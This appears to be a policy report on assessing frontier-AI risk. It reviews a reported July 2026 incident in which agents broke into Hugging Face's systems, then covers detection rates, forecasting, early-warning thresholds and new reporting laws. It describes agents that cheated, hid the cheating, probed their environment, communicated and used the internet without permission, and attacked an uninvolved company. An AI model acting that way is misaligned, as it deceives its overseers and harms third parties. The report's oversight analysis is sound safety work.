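In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call the July attack the first "publicly disclosed and verified" case of AI models independently compromising an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish. The qualification matters because OpenAI's agents had already taken over the wiki in May, but the public didn't know it.

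These incidents began by May, but all of them were disclosed between July and October. Much of what changed in July was that companies started searching for incidents, so a timeline based on disclosure dates would misleadingly suggest that agents suddenly became dangerous that month. OpenAI's account also grew after its first statement, which described a single evaluation. The public learned only in August that agents had been exchanging messages for months, as Fortune (2026) reported.

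Such cases can easily stay hidden. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 47,000. A check of 1,000 random transcripts would have had about a 2% chance of finding even one. The victims couldn't be relied on to report the incidents either, since two of the three didn't know about them. Even after the full search, the count rose to four within six weeks.

The usual correction for late reports works when reports arrive at a fairly steady pace. It would have failed here, because one company's disclosure led another to search old records all at once. In June the count was zero, so the corrected count would also have been zero.

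At the end of August, METR (2026) stated that a first scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. The scan was preliminary, but it is better evidence that no such incidents occurred than a lack of reports from a developer that hasn't searched. Incident records would be much more useful if each entry gave the date of the event, the date of discovery and the number of test runs searched. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for the Hugging Face attack, dated July 11. That date is reasonable for the intrusion, but the entry gives no information about the signs in May.

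### The Senate hearing and better early warnings

METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on September 30. His written testimony, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), covers the July attack, patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), Painter told senators that the agents had found ways to cheat and then spent days trying to hide it. The attack on Hugging Face was an offshoot of that effort. Senator Andy Kim worried that many agent incidents may never become public, so policymakers can't know the true scale.

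The July attack fits a pattern METR had already documented. According to The Decoder, METR's May report listed 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such behavior. Most of the 44 incidents did far less damage than the July attack, so they are useful as early warnings. Researchers could use METR's ratings of overreach and deception to track whether new cases are becoming more serious.

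Developers could look for warnings even earlier, during training. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model behind the attack, it found that agents had probed the limits of their environment and communicated without permission more often as training went on. Indicators like these might have prompted a closer look in June.

But OpenAI found these trends with monitoring software that it had improved after the attack, when it knew what to look for. The software it had in June might have missed them. Similar trends may also appear in training runs that never lead to an attack. If 50 runs showed the same rise and only one led to an attack, the rise would justify an inspection but be a poor reason to predict an attack. OpenAI could check how often this happens by running the improved software on records of earlier models, and it could publish the number of false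 alarms.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing organization Apollo Research, made a related recommendation at the hearing, calling for independent evaluations throughout a model's development and stronger monitoring during training as well as after release. These measures would have covered the period in May and June when the behavior first appeared.

### What one summer can prove

Suppose one forecaster had given a 60% chance of an incident like July's during 2026, and another had given 20%. The first considered the incident three times as likely as the second did. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now give 3 to 1 odds, or 75%, that the first has the better method, which is a useful shift from 50% but far from proof.

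The attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's four cases and AISI's incident are closer to one or two pieces of evidence than to six, because they weren't independent. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and all six incidents arose in testing, mostly in tests of hacking skills. Counting them as six independent successes would raise the odds to 729 to 1, which would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

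Even this modest calculation can't be done for the four assessments, because none of them gave a probability for such an event. "Plausibly" would have seemed just as justified if no such event had happened that summer. METR's expectation of change within months was more testable, since a year without any sign of growing danger would have counted against it.

The July incident was a single event, but it is enough to refute the claim that agents would attack an uninvolved company only if a person told them to. It is much weaker evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and given the agents tasks that may have had no solution.

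It also provides little evidence about whether better forecasts would have prevented the attack. By late May, OpenAI had directly observed agents doing what they weren't supposed to do, which was more useful than any forecast. A published warning would have helped only if it had led someone to report that observation to the people who could stop the tests. If METR's next assessment gives a probability that agents will break into another outside company within six months, readers can check that forecast when the six months are over.

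## How often must risk be reassessed, and with what access to evidence?

An assessment describes AI as it was when researchers gathered the evidence, and the faster AI changes, the sooner that description goes out of date. If a capability doubles every d months and the evidence is L months old, the capability has since grown by a factor of:

2^(L/d)

If a capability doubles every four months and the evidence is eight months old, the capability has doubled twice and is now four times the published figure. If it doubles only once a year, it is now about 1.6 times the published figure.

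### Updating an old figure

The 2026 International AI Safety Report states that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. It uses evidence published before December 2025, so that evidence was at least a year old by December 2026. The table projects the half-hour figure forward one year, using three estimates of how fast time horizons double.

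| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Half an hour becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (since 2024, METR's newer tasks) | 17-fold | 8.6 hours |
| 109 days (since 2024, METR's original tasks) | 10-fold | 5.1 hours |
| 7 months (2019 to 2025) | 3.3-fold | 1.6 hours |

The first row uses METR's January 2026 estimate, which is based on its enlarged set of tasks. At that pace, the half-hour figure was already somewhat low when the report came out in February, because it would have grown to about 48 minutes in two months. The Key Updates published between editions help by reducing L.

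These extrapolations are valid only if the success rate stays the same. Half an hour is close to GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes, whereas its 50% horizon was over two hours. The 12 hours measured for Claude Opus 4.6 is also a 50% horizon, and those are typically about five times as long as 80% horizons. Comparing it directly with the half hour would therefore suggest 24-fold growth, when growth at the same success rate would be only about fivefold. Using the doubling time of one horizon for the other is more defensible, since METR finds that the two follow very similar trends.

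The right doubling time also depends on the question. Naam reports that OpenAI's horizon on its own internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's graph predict. A company planning its staffing should use the slower rate, but the faster rate is probably a better guide to hacking.

Even specialists can choose a doubling time that is soon out of date. On January 14, 2026, when the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later METR had measured 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. The new model came out two and a half months after the previous record holder, which would imply a doubling time of about two months. But the measurement was so uncertain that the true growth could have been anywhere from almost nothing to 13-fold. An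 assessment would stay useful for longer if it listed the date of the evidence, the success rate and a range of doubling times beside each figure.

### Where to set an early warning

The same arithmetic shows how far below the danger level an early-warning threshold should be. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the threshold on one test, so nobody reacts until the next. The developer then needs time to respond. Capability keeps growing throughout, so the highest safe setting is:

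alert level = danger level ÷ 2^((time between tests + response time) ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a developer decides that a model with a 32-hour horizon would be dangerous without better security. It tests every three months and needs another three to install the security. If horizons double every six months, they will double once in those six months, so the developer should set its alert at 16 hours. If growth speeds up to a doubling every three months, horizons will double twice, and the alert should be at 8 hours. The table shows what happens if the developer leaves it at 16.

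| | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Test that just misses the alert | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Next test, 3 months later | 23 hours | 32 hours |
| Security ready, 3 months after that | 32 hours | 64 hours |

In the faster case, the model has already reached the danger level when the alarm goes off, and the horizon is twice that level by the time the new security is in place. The developer followed its policy exactly, but the policy was based on the old rate of growth.

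With continuous testing, the 16-hour threshold would be just low enough, because the horizon would double once while the developer installed the security. If the doubling time fell to two months, though, even continuous testing would not be enough, because the horizon would reach about 45 hours before the security was ready. The developer would have to lower the threshold or prepare the security in advance. Preparing in advance is often better because it works even if the growth estimate is wrong.

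Real thresholds need a further margin for error. If a test might understate a model's horizon by a factor of 1.5, the 8-hour alert should drop to about 5 hours. The formula also assumes smooth growth, but models arrive one at a time and some are far better than their predecessors. Developers should therefore test each new model before their staff start using it, even if the next quarterly test is only weeks away.

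A lower threshold also has a drawback. If horizons were still doubling every six months, an 8-hour alert would go off six months earlier than necessary. That matters little if engineers only start preparing in response, but it matters a lot if the alert stops a product launch.

An early warning also has to reach the people who need it. METR judged that Anthropic's models of July 15 had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but the public did not learn this until 113 days later, on November 5.

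### Fixed dates, dashboards and triggers

Fixed dates make assessments easier to compare and leave time to check them. They also prevent a company from putting off a review because it is busy. But a yearly report that takes two months to prepare contains evidence that is two months old on publication day and 14 months old just before the next edition. If a capability doubles every four months, the published figure is too low by a factor of 1.4 at first and 11 by the end. At that rate, the figure in a quarterly report that takes one month to prepare is never too low by more than a factor of two.

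A continuously updated dashboard keeps the evidence fresher and can show gradual changes that no single event would reveal. Its main weakness is false alarms. If a dashboard tracks 20 indicators, each with a 1% chance of crossing its alert line by accident at any check, weekly checks would produce about ten false alarms a year and quarterly checks about one. Staff may stop investigating alerts after a few false alarms.

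One remedy is to wait until an indicator has been over the line for two weeks in a row. If the errors were independent, this would reduce false alarms to about one a decade. The extra week would make little difference, since a capability that doubles every three months grows by only about 5% in a week. However, waiting won't reveal errors that persist from week to week, such as a broken test task.

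Weekly changes can be misleading. A measurement error of 20% would hide a week's growth of 5%, but not three months' growth. Changes in method add more noise. Between February 6 and May 8, 2026, METR updated its time-horizon page five times, once to correct an error in the analysis. A reader who looked only at the graph could have mistaken the correction for a change in the models.

Reviews can also start in response to an event, such as the release of a new model, an incident or a decision to give agents more access. This concentrates effort where the danger may have changed, but somebody has to recognize the event. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using the internet without permission, but this did not lead to a review that prevented the July attack. Risk that builds up through thousands of small decisions may never produce an obvious event to start a review.

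A partial solution is to start a review whenever an important indicator has doubled since the last review. If agent use doubled every six months, there would be two reviews a year, rising to four if it began doubling every three months, without anyone having to rewrite the policy.

The three schedules work best in combination. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous assessment by outside evaluators working inside a company, targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes, and a detailed public report at least every quarter. This seems right, because evaluators who know the company's systems can investigate an unusual result before it causes alarm, and readers get results on a schedule that leaves time for checking. The paper would accept periodic reviews until continuous assessment is feasible. It also discusses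 unannounced assessments, which would make it harder for a company to prepare for an inspection.

Arranging access before an incident matters as well. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack could not query the model involved or directly examine OpenAI's infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Evaluators already working at OpenAI would have known its systems and could have started sooner.

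### What the law requires

Until recently, nearly all this evidence was available only if companies chose to share it. New laws in three American states and the European Union's rules now require companies to provide some of it. The New York and Illinois details in the table come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

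| Rules | Start | Evidence required from the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | August 2025 | Reports to the EU's AI Office, incident reports within 2 to 15 days, outside evaluations |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
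| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, yearly independent audits from 2028 |

California shortens its reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's deadline depends on the harm, with two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious damage to health or property.

These deadlines start only when a developer learns of the incident. OpenAI's security alert came 68 days after an agent left the first note for other agents, so earlier detection would have mattered much more than a reporting deadline of three days, as in New York, instead of California's 15. Anthropic could not have reported its three intrusions before it searched its records.

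The definition of an incident can matter even more. California's law covers loss of control of a model if this causes death or bodily injury, and deception of the developer if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July attack injured nobody, so whether the law would require a report depends on how the second rule is interpreted. A regulator who wants early warnings needs to hear about such cases before anyone is injured.

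Much of the evidence will also stay confidential. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, and the state will publish only an anonymized yearly summary, so researchers will learn roughly how many incidents are reported but won't be able to study each one. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, and the public cannot request these either. Companies may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security from the documents they publish, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

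The EU's Code is voluntary, but companies use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Under the Act, the European Commission can demand documents and evaluate models itself, so it doesn't have to rely on what companies report. The Code generally requires developers to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. If capabilities double every 89 days, they could grow about fourfold between updates.

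Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. According to Charnock and colleagues, the audit covers compliance with the law's requirements. An auditor could therefore approve a company that follows a weak safety framework. The audit would still be useful, since outsiders rarely know whether companies keep their promises, but it wouldn't measure how dangerous the models are.

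*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's November study of SB 53, describes the law as a response to the evidence dilemma. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check what they say. The study supports this approach but finds that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also calls for preparing for AI that fully automates AI research. Much still depends on which companies California covers, how detailed it expects their frameworks to be and how it sorts incident reports. Some of the contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in those decisions, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California agency that receives the reports.

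Companies may soon face overlapping reporting duties. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* offers a common standard for reports on internal use that would satisfy three sets of rules. This would save companies work, and if developers all described their safeguards and remaining risks the same way, researchers could compare them more easily.

### The AI Security Institute's October priorities

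Britain's AISI is one of the most experienced government testing teams, but it has no legal power to make companies share their models. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but warn that its access, which depends on the goodwill of leading developers, has been under threat.

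On October 12, AISI published its priorities in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). AISI finds that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. It therefore wants to work with developers on new technical practices and controls, which could later become formal standards. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the guidance as addressing gaps that appear during training and evaluation.

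The trouble at OpenAI began during training, which supports this change of emphasis. AISI isn't asking for mandatory requirements. That is reasonable while nobody knows which practices work best, because an early law could make companies keep using a poor method. But without such requirements, AISI can do little about a developer that ignores its advice.

### METR's proposal for inside access

In October 2026, METR proposed that evaluators with inside access regularly assess the danger of losing control of advanced AI, to keep the public better informed about it. METR would be an obvious candidate to do this work, so it has an interest in the proposal being adopted.

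Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are often too vague to verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and independent scientists could judge the evidence for themselves. Publication would also expose evaluators who are careless or too friendly to the companies that invite them.

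Charnock and colleagues give a more detailed plan for such assessments. Evaluators would start with how a company monitors its agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models behave as intended. They would get the same access as employees doing similar work. A company that refused a request would have to explain why, and one senior employee would be responsible for responding to the findings. If the company left a serious problem unresolved, evaluators could take it to the board and, eventually, to a government.

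Anthropic argues against publishing all of its evidence because some could help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. Its answer is to show evaluators the evidence and let them publish their conclusions. This is much better than asking the public to trust Anthropic alone, but Cotra objects that readers still have to trust the evaluators' judgment.

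The argument for secrecy is strongest when a document would show a competitor how to build a more capable model, and weaker when it would show only how well a safeguard works. For example, a company could publish the share of test attacks that its monitors missed without revealing how it trains its models. If the details would help an attacker, the company could fix the weakness before publishing them. Regulators could also see the full evidence in confidence, if they have staff who can understand it.

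Companies also worry that evaluators in their offices will come across unrelated secrets, or find something that damages their reputation or leads to a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take away and making them wait before joining a competitor. Companies could remove sensitive details, but evaluators would control the text, so a company couldn't delete a finding just because it was unfavorable. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact person would reduce the time that assessments take from other work. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and food production, where companies also have secrets and reputations to protect.

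The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. These promises could reveal much more evidence than current laws require. But a company could withdraw access after an unfavorable report, when the public would most need an independent account.
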